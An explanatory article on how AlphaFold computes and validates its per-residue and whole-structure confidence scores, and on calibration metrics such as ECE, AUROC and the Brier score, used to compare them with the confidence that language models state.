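# Confidence scores in scientific models and what they could teach language models about reporting uncertainty

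## What is a confidence score, and what makes one good?

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an output is to be right, or how accurate it is. A familiar example is the "70% chance of rain" in a weather forecast. Many scientific models now produce these scores automatically, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write them in their answers. The scores look alike, but some have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

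AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public database of these predictions holds hundreds of millions of structures and has had about 4.5 million users. Each entry shows a 3D model coloured by pLDDT, AlphaFold's own estimate, from 0 to 100, of how well the surroundings of each residue match the real structure. In the scheme that *Fold or flop* describes, dark blue marks scores of 90 and above, cyan 70 to 90, yellow 50 to 70, and orange everything lower. According to *pLDDT*, a course page from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that co-runs the database, both the protein's backbone and its side chains are typically accurate above 90. Above 70, the backbone is usually right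 but some side chains are misplaced. Below 50, either the region has no fixed shape or AlphaFold had too little information to predict it.

(The colours are cruder than the numbers under them. UCSF RBVI's *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*, part of the manual for a molecular viewer, discourages the scheme because a residue just above 70 looks far safer than one just below.)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and it gives a three-paragraph reply ending "I'm 90% sure". The reader can't tell which part of the reply the doubt applies to, or how often earlier replies with the same ending were right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) drew on interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, and found that people interpret an AI's confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways. The displayed confidence still affected their trust, at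 least until they learned whether the answer was correct.

Making the chatbot's 90% as trustworthy as AlphaFold's dark blue would partly require evidence that its confidence matches its accuracy, and developers publish little of it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no figures on whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. AlphaFold's developers wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, to be useful, predictions for all human proteins "must come with a well-calibrated and sequence-resolved confidence measure", meaning one whose scores match the predictions' accuracy and vary along the protein chain.

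### Four ways to express confidence

AlphaFold's scores are learned estimates of error. During training, part of the network learns to predict how closely each piece of a predicted structure will agree with experiment. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses held-out examples to turn any model's scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed average error rate. Selective prediction lets a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, and other questions are left unanswered or sent to a person. Verbalized confidence is a number, or a phrase such as "fairly sure", that the model states in its own output, as the chatbot did above.

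These approaches can be combined. Conformal and selective prediction both need a score to start from, and a verbalized score will do if it is good enough.

### Where a language model's numbers come from

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Every answer therefore has token probabilities, even if nobody asks for a confidence score.

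A language model's token probabilities sometimes work as a confidence score. If a multiple-choice question needs only a letter, the probability on "B" is in effect the model's confidence in B. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, where a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each wording has its own probability, and none of those is the probability that the answer is Paris.

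The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data to produce a "base model". Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It includes further training on chosen examples, rewards for outputs that people prefer, and rewards for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that token probabilities in base models generally match how often the models are right, and that post-training significantly worsens this match.

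### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For every level of confidence p,

share of answers that are right, among those given confidence p = p

so answers given 70% should be right 70% of the time. This is a property of a pile of answers. No single answer can be calibrated, because a single answer is just right or wrong. For pLDDT the definition needs a small change, since a pLDDT of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of anything: residues with a score of 90 should, on average, reach a measured accuracy of 90 when someone compares them with the real structure.

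The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Because the error is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers often report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of nine points.

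ECE also depends on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between confidence groups. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own use of ECE. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence to 50 answers, all of them right, and 99% to another 50, of which 45 are right. The model is more confident in the set with more errors. But if a single group covers 90 to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. Splitting that group at 95% raises ECE to 0.09, even though the answers and confidence scores are the same.

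That last defect is a failure of discrimination, which is how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten points to all of them doesn't change it.

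### The Brier score, and why it pays to be honest

One number that responds to both properties came out of weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing at the US Weather Bureau, where the worry was that marking forecasters would corrupt them. A forecaster under a bad marking scheme might take to "hedging" or "playing the system", since working out what a forecast will do to one's score is often easier than working out the weather. Brier's remedy was to mark probabilities by their squared distance from what happened. In its modern yes-or-no form,

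Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence stated for answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squares over both "rain" and "no rain", so the original figures are twice as large.)

To see why this discourages gaming, suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the forecaster states q. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

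p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the best report is the true probability. Multiplying out the expected penalty gives (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second, which no choice of q can lower, comes from the uncertainty of the question itself.

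*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through the case of p = 0.7. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating either 90% or 50% gives 0.25.

Squaring the distance between q and the outcome makes honest reporting the best strategy. If the marker used the plain distance instead, the expected penalty at p = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. A forecaster who honestly reported 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42, while one who claimed 100% would expect only 0.30, so the simpler rule would reward forecasters for misreporting their confidence.

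Statisticians call a scoring method a proper scoring rule if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) is the standard treatment. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Putting 99% on a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.98 under Brier and 4.6 under log loss.

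Pre-training applies log loss to every token, which probably explains much of the good calibration of base models. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, moving some probability away from its top answers would lower its loss, and training should find so easy an improvement. They fully prove only part of this argument, but their experiments support all of it. Rewards for outputs that people like contain no proper scoring rule, so they don't carry the same guarantee of honesty, which holds only when a forecaster's sole aim is to minimise the score.

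### Three models and a hundred questions

Three imaginary models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence score of 70%. Model B gives 50 answers a score of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 50%, and 25 of them are right. Model C splits the questions the same way as B, but it gives the first 50 answers a score of 99% and the rest 90%.

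| Model | Confidence on each half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 90%, 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 99%, 90% | 0.245 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives no information about any particular answer. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can build a score like this, which is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stating the average accuracy every time can push ECE toward zero. Brier noticed the same problem in weather forecasts. In a sample of ten forecasts with rain on three occasions, a constant 30% would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, or 0.21 on today's, the same as Model A. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, less than half the constant forecast's score, because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

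Model C has the opposite fault. It ranks answers as well as B does, so the two have the same AUROC. But a user who acts on every answer scored above 85% would act on 50 of B's answers, of which 5 are wrong, and on all 100 of C's, of which 30 are wrong.

The Brier score splits in a way that shows where each model loses. Murphy, a meteorologist, published the split in 1973, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls it standard today:

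Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast at the average rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A gets exactly this score because its discrimination and miscalibration terms are both zero. Model B's discrimination lowers its score by 0.04, to 0.17. Model C's discrimination lowers its score by the same amount, but its miscalibration adds 0.084, so it scores 0.254, which is worse than A.

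C's fault is easier to fix than A's. Relabelling C's 99% as 90% and its 90% as 50% turns it into Model B, but no relabelling can fix A, because all its answers have the same score. Careless relabelling can even make a good model more like A, as Resin (2026) shows with seven image classifiers in *Calibration in Context*. One published recalibration method sorts a model's probabilities into bins and replaces each with the frequency observed in its bin. On a test with 100 kinds of object, this method cut the miscalibration term by more than nine-tenths, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and reduced the share of images classified correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%. The researchers who had praised the method had looked only at calibration error.

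A Brier score means little without the model's accuracy beside it. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions and states 25% each time scores 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. That is a better (lower) score than Model A's, even though Model A is right on 70% of its questions, because p(1 − p) is 0.1875 for a 25% chance and 0.21 for a 70% chance.

### What the numbers rest on

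Every figure in the table depends on knowing which 70 answers were right. That requires ground truth, the independent answer or measurement against which an output is checked. For a rain forecast, ground truth is whether it rained. For AlphaFold, it is a protein structure determined by experiment, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports tests of pLDDT on structures released after the system's training data ended. A multiple-choice test has an answer key. Three paragraphs of advice about medicines have no answer key, so someone must decide what counts as right, perhaps sentence by sentence, before anybody can say whether 90% was too high.

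A score checked against ground truth on one set of cases may also be unreliable on another. Model B was well calibrated on 100 particular questions, but on harder ones it may still put 90% on answers that are right 60% of the time. Statisticians call it distribution shift when people use a score on cases that differ from those on which it was fitted or checked. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) gives a clear example. The study trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed true accuracy. In other domains they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers concentrated on one option. A model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent, so its confidence would be high even though its answer was wrong.

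A confidence score therefore has to pass three tests before it deserves the trust that biologists place in dark blue. First, it must match the truth, in both calibration and discrimination, on the kind of case where people will use it. Second, it must remain reliable when training rewards a model for sounding sure, or when a person tries to get a high score for a bad output. Third, there must be a ground truth to check it against. For a protein, this is a measured structure. For the reply about medicines, it might be a pharmacist's verdict on each claim, though people may never ask for one.

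## How does AlphaFold produce a confidence for each part of its output?

A protein is a folded chain of residues (amino acids), often several hundred long. The 20 common kinds of residue share the same few backbone atoms, but each has its own side chain. A predicted structure gives coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens. Biologists measure these positions in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. They often compare two structures using only each residue's alpha carbon (Cα), the backbone atom that holds the side chain.

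AlphaFold 2, the version behind the public database, takes in a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the related sequences contain clues about which residues are close together. The network condenses the sequences into 384 numbers for each residue and 128 for each pair of residues, then turns those numbers into coordinates. Small extra parts of the network compute the confidence scores from the same numbers.

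### lDDT: how accurate is one residue?

AlphaFold's best-known confidence score, pLDDT, is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT), which measures accuracy against an experimental structure. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, lDDT dates from the ninth round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released.

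*AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* sets out the calculation for one residue:

1. In the experimental structure, find every other Cα within 15 Å of the residue's own Cα.
2. Measure the distance to each of these neighbours in both structures, and note how much the two distances differ.
3. Find the share of distances that differ by less than 0.5 Å. Do the same for 1 Å, 2 Å and 4 Å.
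4. Average the four shares and put the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

As a formula, adapted to a single residue i from the version in *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*:

lDDTᵢ = 100 × ¼ × Σₖ (share of neighbours j for which |predicted distance − true distance| < Δₖ)

where Δₖ takes the values 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours. The prediction preserves 10 of the distances to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The residue's lDDT is the average of these shares (50%, 70%, 90% and 100%), which is 77.5. Larger errors lower the score more. A distance off by 0.7 Å misses one threshold and takes 1.25 points off a perfect score, while one off by 3 Å misses three and takes off 3.75.

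Computing lDDT doesn't require laying one structure on top of the other, which matters for proteins with several compact parts, called domains. If AlphaFold gets two domains exactly right but joins them at the wrong angle, no single overlay will match both. lDDT will still be close to 100 for most residues, because most of their neighbours are in the same domain.

The Cα version of lDDT also misses some errors. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* notes that it does not penalize clashing atoms. A mirror image of the true structure would also score 100, because reflection leaves every distance unchanged. Even a perfect forecast of lDDT would miss these errors.

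### pLDDT: predicting lDDT without the experiment

Most proteins in the database have no experimental structure, so AlphaFold has to estimate lDDT. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) explains the mechanism line by line. Once the coordinates are finished, the same small network processes every residue, passing the residue's 384 numbers through two hidden layers of 128 units each. It produces 50 probabilities, one for each two-point band of lDDT from 0 to 100. The network has only about 73,000 parameters.

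The published score is the average of the band midpoints, weighted by probability:

pLDDT = Σₖ pₖ × vₖ, where vₖ = 1, 3, 5, …, 99

If the network assigns a probability of 50% to the band centred at 91, 30% to the one at 89 and 20% to the one at 71, the pLDDT is 45.5 + 26.7 + 14.2 = 86.4.

This average doesn't show how spread out the prediction is. A residue has a pLDDT of 70 whether the network splits its probability evenly between scores of 69 and 71 or between 41 and 99. In the first case the network predicts a middling result, and in the second it predicts either a very good one or a bad one.

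During training, AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein whose real structure is known. The training software calculates the true lDDT of every residue in that prediction and finds the band it falls in. The loss (the penalty that training reduces) is log loss on that band, so the small network's expected loss is lowest when the probability it gives each band matches the true probability. For the residue with an lDDT of 77.5, putting 20% on the band from 76 to 78 gives a loss of 1.6, and putting 2% there gives a loss of 3.9.

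Hayduk notes that the final layer starts at zero, so every band begins with a probability of 2% and every residue with a pLDDT of 50. AlphaFold has to learn any higher or lower confidence from the accuracy of its own predictions.

DP Technology (2021), a Beijing company, released its own training code for AlphaFold 2 with the default settings unchanged. The pLDDT loss has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the main structure loss, which presumably keeps the confidence output from interfering with structure prediction. The pLDDT loss also counts only when the experimental structure has a resolution between 0.1 and 3.0 Å. Resolution measures the finest detail the experiment could distinguish, so lower numbers mean a sharper structure. A blurry structure is poor ground truth because a disagreement with it might come from experimental error.

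That filter probably also keeps AlphaFold's own predictions out of the confidence loss. In the last round of training, three in every four examples were structures that an earlier copy of AlphaFold had predicted, and predictions have no resolution. Without the filter, pLDDT would partly measure agreement with that earlier copy. *Fold or flop* likewise describes the confidence output as learning from structures that experimenters solved with X-rays and electron microscopes.

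EMBL-EBI labels the four colour bands very high (above 90), confident (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). These cut-offs are not used in training. DeepMind set the top cut-off at 90 because side chains that score above it usually point the right way. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) reports that 30% to 40% of residues are in the bottom two bands for many of the organisms biologists study most. AlphaFold still gives coordinates for every residue, so the score is the only sign that a position may be unreliable.

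### PAE: are the parts in the right place relative to each other?

pLDDT can miss a wrong angle between two well-predicted domains. EMBL-EBI warns that high pLDDT in every domain doesn't mean AlphaFold is confident about how the domains are arranged.

Predicted aligned error, or PAE, fills this gap. *AlphaFold Error Estimates* (Goddard, 2022) defines it as the expected error in the position of residue x when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue y. To measure the actual error, one would move the predicted structure until residue y had the right position and orientation, then measure how far residue x was from its true position. AlphaFold estimates this error for every x and y, so a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 values, usually shown as a square heatmap.

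The error for a pair of residues depends on which one is used for the alignment. If AlphaFold has rotated residue y 10 degrees too far, aligning on y rotates the rest of the protein too, and puts residue x, 30 Å away, about 5 Å out of place. Aligning on x instead might leave y almost exactly where it should be.

PAE works much like pLDDT, but it starts from the 128 numbers for each pair of residues. A single layer turns them into probabilities over 64 bands of error, each half an ångström wide except the last, which covers all larger errors. The PAE is again the probability-weighted average. DeepMind added this output after the 2020 CASP contest by training its finished models a little further. In DP Technology's copy of the settings, the PAE term's weight in the training loss is zero by default and 0.1 in the model versions that output PAE.

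A hypothetical protein has two domains joined by a flexible linker. Its pLDDT is 95 throughout both domains. The PAE is 1.5 Å for two residues in the same domain and 25 Å for two residues in different domains. A researcher can therefore rely on the predicted structure of either domain, but not on the predicted gap between them. Goddard's rule of thumb is that a PAE below about 5 Å between two domains indicates a confident prediction of their relative position.

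Rules of thumb like this can hide what the full grid shows. Goddard gives the example of a DNA topoisomerase, an enzyme made of two copies of the same chain. An X-ray structure showed that the predicted overall shape of the chains was wrong. The viewing software groups residues with low PAE into coloured blocks, and at its default setting the blocks suggested that the shape was right. A stricter cut-off on the same PAE values revealed the uncertainty.

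### pTM and ipTM: one number for the whole

Ranking structures requires a single score rather than a grid of 90,000 numbers, so AlphaFold also produces pTM, a prediction of the TM-score (template modelling score). The TM-score rates the overall similarity of two structures from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means they have the same general fold.

AlphaFold calculates pTM from the same error probabilities as PAE:

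pTM = the highest value, over all residues i, of (1/N) × Σⱼ E[1 / (1 + (eᵢⱼ/d₀)²)]

Here N is the number of residues, eᵢⱼ is the error at residue j when the structures are aligned on residue i, and E is the average over the predicted probabilities. The constant d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(N − 15) − 1.8 adjusts for protein size. A residue with no error contributes 1, a residue with an error of d₀ contributes one half, and a badly misplaced residue contributes almost nothing. The formula takes the highest value because the TM-score uses the best-fitting overlay.

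For the imaginary protein, d₀ is about 6.4 Å. If the errors are exactly 1.5 Å and 25 Å, each residue in the same domain as i contributes 0.95, and each residue in the other domain contributes 0.06. The pTM is therefore about 0.50, even though every residue has a pLDDT of 95.

Many proteins work by attaching to other proteins, and a later version of AlphaFold 2 predicts several chains together. It adds a score, ipTM (the "i" is for "interface"), which uses the pTM formula but counts only pairs of residues in different chains. If the two domains were separate chains with the same errors, pTM would still be 0.50, but ipTM would be 0.06. Each predicted chain would be good, but the predicted fit between them would be unreliable.

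*Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* gives the usual way of combining the two:

model confidence = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM

which comes to 0.15 in this example. The heavy weight on ipTM keeps a pair of well-folded chains from ranking highly when their arrangement is a guess. (ipTM has a flaw of its own, since the average includes residues nowhere near the interface.)

| Score | Attached to | Scale | What it estimates |
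|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | Each residue | 0 to 100, higher is better | Accuracy of the residue's surroundings |
| PAE | Each ordered pair of residues | 0 to about 32 Å, lower is better | Error in the position of one residue relative to the other |
| pTM | The whole structure | 0 to 1, higher is better | Accuracy of the overall shape |
| ipTM | The chains in a complex | 0 to 1, higher is better | Accuracy of the chains' relative positions |

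DeepMind trained five versions of the AlphaFold network, ran all of them on each protein and kept the structure with the highest predicted confidence. This selection slightly biases the reported confidence upward, because the highest of five imperfect estimates is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that predicts proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Because a drug has no residues, AlphaFold 3 uses smaller units for its scores. It gives a pLDDT to every atom and a PAE to each pair of "tokens". *The Illustrated AlphaFold* explains that a token is one standard amino acid, one standard nucleotide (the unit of DNA and RNA), or a single atom of anything else.

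AlphaFold 3's confidence was harder to train because of the way it builds structures. AlphaFold 2 predicts a complete structure at every training step, and that structure can be compared with the experimental one. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness over many small steps. During training, the network learns these steps one at a time by undoing some amount of scrambling applied to a known structure. This doesn't produce a complete prediction, so there are no errors from a complete prediction to train the confidence output on.

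Abramson and colleagues solved this by running a short version of the diffusion process during training, with fewer and larger steps than a normal prediction. This produces a complete structure that is rougher than a finished prediction but good enough to compare with the experimental one. The measured errors become the training targets for pLDDT, PAE and a new score that predicts errors in the distances between tokens. This method introduces a small distribution shift, because the confidence outputs are trained on structures from the short run but users apply them to structures from the full process.

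Diffusion also gives a different structure each time it runs. AlphaFold 3 normally generates five structures from each random starting point, all based on the same internal description of the molecules. A confidence output that used only that description would give all five the same score, so AlphaFold 3 also uses the distances between parts of each finished structure.

At least one of AlphaFold 3's checks uses a fixed rule instead of being learned. EMBL-EBI lists a yes-or-no flag among the model's outputs, which marks a structure if more than 100 atoms in a chain, or more than half of the chain, clash with others. Flagged structures receive a heavy penalty in the ranking. A chatbot's developers could add similar checks, such as whether a cited paper exists.

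### The design features behind the scores

Four features of AlphaFold's design make these scores possible:

1. Every residue has a graded ground truth. lDDT gives partial credit, so each residue provides more information than a simple right or wrong, and the score applies to a part small enough for a biologist to use or ignore on its own.
2. A separate output predicts error and has no other job. It doesn't choose the coordinates, and its loss depends only on how well it forecasts their accuracy. Researchers have trained similar outputs for language models.
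3. There is a large archive of checked cases. Cazals and Sarti put the Protein Data Bank, the public collection of experimental structures, at about 230,000 entries. AlphaFold 2 trained on those released by the end of April 2018. Its main training run used around 10 million examples of up to 256 residues each, so even if only a quarter were experimental, the confidence output could have learned from hundreds of millions of marked residues, many of them repeats.
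4. Training gives no reward for appearing confident. A score of 95 on a residue that turns out to deserve 60 makes the loss worse, and so does a score of 60 on one that deserves 95. At no point in training did people rate the structures by how sure AlphaFold seemed.

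## How well do AlphaFold's scores match experiment?

On average, pLDDT matches experiment very closely. DeepMind checked it on proteins whose structures experimenters released after April 2018, when AlphaFold 2's training data ends. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* gives the result for 10,215 protein chains with 2,756,569 residues. For every residue, the team compared pLDDT with the lDDT that the prediction actually achieved, and fitted a straight line:

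lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The fitted line gives an average lDDT of 89 for residues with a pLDDT of 90 and 50 for those with a pLDDT of 50, so pLDDT has very little bias.

Single residues are much less predictable. The correlation between pLDDT and lDDT was 0.73, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. pLDDT therefore accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy between residues (0.73 squared is 0.53). For example, if half the residues with a pLDDT of 80 have an lDDT of 95 and the other half have 65, the scores are correct on average, but each is off by 15 points.

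Averaging over a whole protein removes much of this scatter. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024) compared whole-protein averages for single-chain proteins from the 2022 CASP contest and found a correlation of 0.97. pLDDT is therefore better at showing which proteins AlphaFold has predicted well than which residues.

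Whether pLDDT is slightly too high or too low depends on which version of lDDT it is compared with. Edmunds and colleagues found it a little below the Cα version, which AlphaFold 2 learns to predict, but above the version that counts all atoms. This difference might explain why *3D-equivariant graph neural networks for protein model quality assessment* reports that AlphaFold 2 systematically overestimated its accuracy on a different set of proteins.

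AlphaFold 3's pLDDT seems to be more accurate. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) compared the scores that 54 research groups submitted for 93 protein domains. The best results all came from groups that mostly gave a score for each atom, and the top groups had all used AlphaFold 3. Scoring each atom explains only part of the improvement.

### Checking predictions against electron density

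A chemist can't tell from a correlation how far out of place an atom is likely to be. The experimental structures usually treated as ground truth are also partly interpretation. X-ray crystallography produces a three-dimensional map of electron density, and a researcher builds a model of the atoms to fit it, then deposits that model in the Protein Data Bank. When AlphaFold's prediction differs from a deposited model, either could be wrong, and some scientists had argued that the prediction might be more accurate.

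Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions with 102 density maps that they computed from X-ray data without using the deposited models. They did use AlphaFold predictions to compute the maps, so any bias should favour AlphaFold. The deposited models still fitted the maps far better, with an average correlation of 0.86, against 0.56 for the predictions.

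The team also laid each prediction over its deposited model and measured the distance between matching Cα atoms:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Baseline: same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The baseline matters because proteins flex, and a protein's neighbours in a crystal push on it, so two good experiments never agree exactly. Even above 90, AlphaFold's typical error was twice the normal difference between crystals. (The figures for low scores are shakier, since only 4% of the residues in this sample scored below 80.)

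Terwilliger and colleagues examined side chains separately by moving each predicted side chain onto the deposited backbone. They found that 20% of side chains in residues with a pLDDT of at least 70 were at least 1.5 Å from their deposited positions, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the density map. The true error rate probably lies between those two figures, because the test for incompatibility detects only clear cases. The same comparison between pairs of crystals gave 6% and 2%.

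AlphaFold predicted the residues that matter to biologists no more accurately than the rest. The papers describing these structures mentioned 733 residues by name, and AlphaFold's side chain was incompatible with the map for 53 of them, again 7%.

### What "very high confidence" should mean to a user

AlphaFold's scores can be well calibrated even though 10% of residues scored above 90 have large errors. The calibration test uses lDDT, which compares distances within 15 Å of a residue. Terwilliger and colleagues measured errors by overlaying whole proteins, so a slight bend in the middle of a prediction moves everything at the far end.

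Much of the error was of this kind. Atoms 4 to 8 Å apart in the deposited model had typical distance errors of about 0.1 Å, the same as between pairs of crystals. For atoms about 50 Å apart, the error was 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystals. The team then used software to bend each prediction smoothly towards its deposited model. This reduced the median error for a whole protein from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, which matched the crystal pairs after the same treatment. A residue can therefore be correctly given a pLDDT of 95 and still be 2 Å from its true position.

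Other errors were local, and pLDDT did not reveal them. In one protein, AlphaFold gave six consecutive residues scores above 90, although their predicted backbone clearly did not fit the experimental density.

In practice, "very high confidence" means that the local shape is probably right, that the typical error in position is about 0.6 Å, and that roughly one residue in ten is more than 2 Å out. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but they matter a lot when designing a drug to fit a pocket. Suppose ten side chains line the pocket and each has a 7% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong side chain would be 52%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but even a pocket with very high confidence throughout still needs to be checked by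 experiment.

### What the scores leave out

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without the drugs, metal ions or chemical modifications that may be attached to it in a cell. Many proteins change shape when something binds to them, and a high pLDDT for one shape does not mean the protein has no others.

DeepMind ran into this problem when it tested pTM, the whole-structure score, on 151 long chains. The correlation between pTM and the real TM-score was 0.84. The most overconfident prediction looked like a plausible alternative shape of the protein, so AlphaFold's only error may have been predicting a different shape from the one the experimenters had captured.

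pLDDT also leaves out the placement of domains, which is why users need PAE. Nor is it a measure of stiffness: *Fold or flop* cites earlier work which found that pLDDT does not track local flexibility in compact proteins. The same paper describes two kinds of physically implausible structure that often score above 70. One is a helix of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, and the other is a long coil of strands called a beta solenoid.

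Some researchers use confidence scores as a rough guide to how strongly two proteins bind, although the scores don't estimate binding strength. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody--Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) compared the confidence score ipTM with measured binding strengths for antibody variants. The average correlation was −0.02 for AlphaFold 3, and 0.13 and 0.07 for two other structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2. Correlations for single experiments ranged from −0.53 with AlphaFold 3 in one to 0.71 with Boltz-2 in another.

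### What a low score means

Many proteins contain stretches with no fixed shape, which biologists call disordered. One estimate is that 37% to 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered. AlphaFold usually gives these residues a low pLDDT.

This makes pLDDT a good detector of disorder, although nobody trained it for that purpose. DeepMind tested it on a public benchmark of 178,124 residues and got an AUROC of 0.897, which means a disordered residue scored lower than an ordered one about 90% of the time. This was competitive with the best specialised program. Another AlphaFold output, trained to predict whether an experiment can locate a residue, did slightly better, at 0.921.

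But disorder is only one explanation for a low score. The region may take a fixed shape only when it binds a partner that is missing from the prediction, or it may have a fixed shape that AlphaFold failed to find. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the thing being predicted and epistemic when it comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. A better model can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. pLDDT mixes the two, and *Estimating protein flexibility via uncertainty quantification of structure prediction models* notes that users can't readily tell from the score whether a region is flexible or unfamiliar to the model.

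The predicted structure sometimes gives a clue. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, surveyed AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins and found three main patterns at low scores:

- "Barbed wire" consists of wide loops that touch nothing and have distorted bond angles. It mostly scores below 50 and usually goes with disorder.
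- "Pseudostructure" looks like isolated, badly formed helices and strands, and can have any score from 20 to 70.
- "Near-predictive" regions are compact and look like normal protein. Some are almost right, and AlphaFold has simply underrated them. Two parts of a human protein complex called eIF3 had low and very low scores, yet their predictions closely matched an experimental structure.

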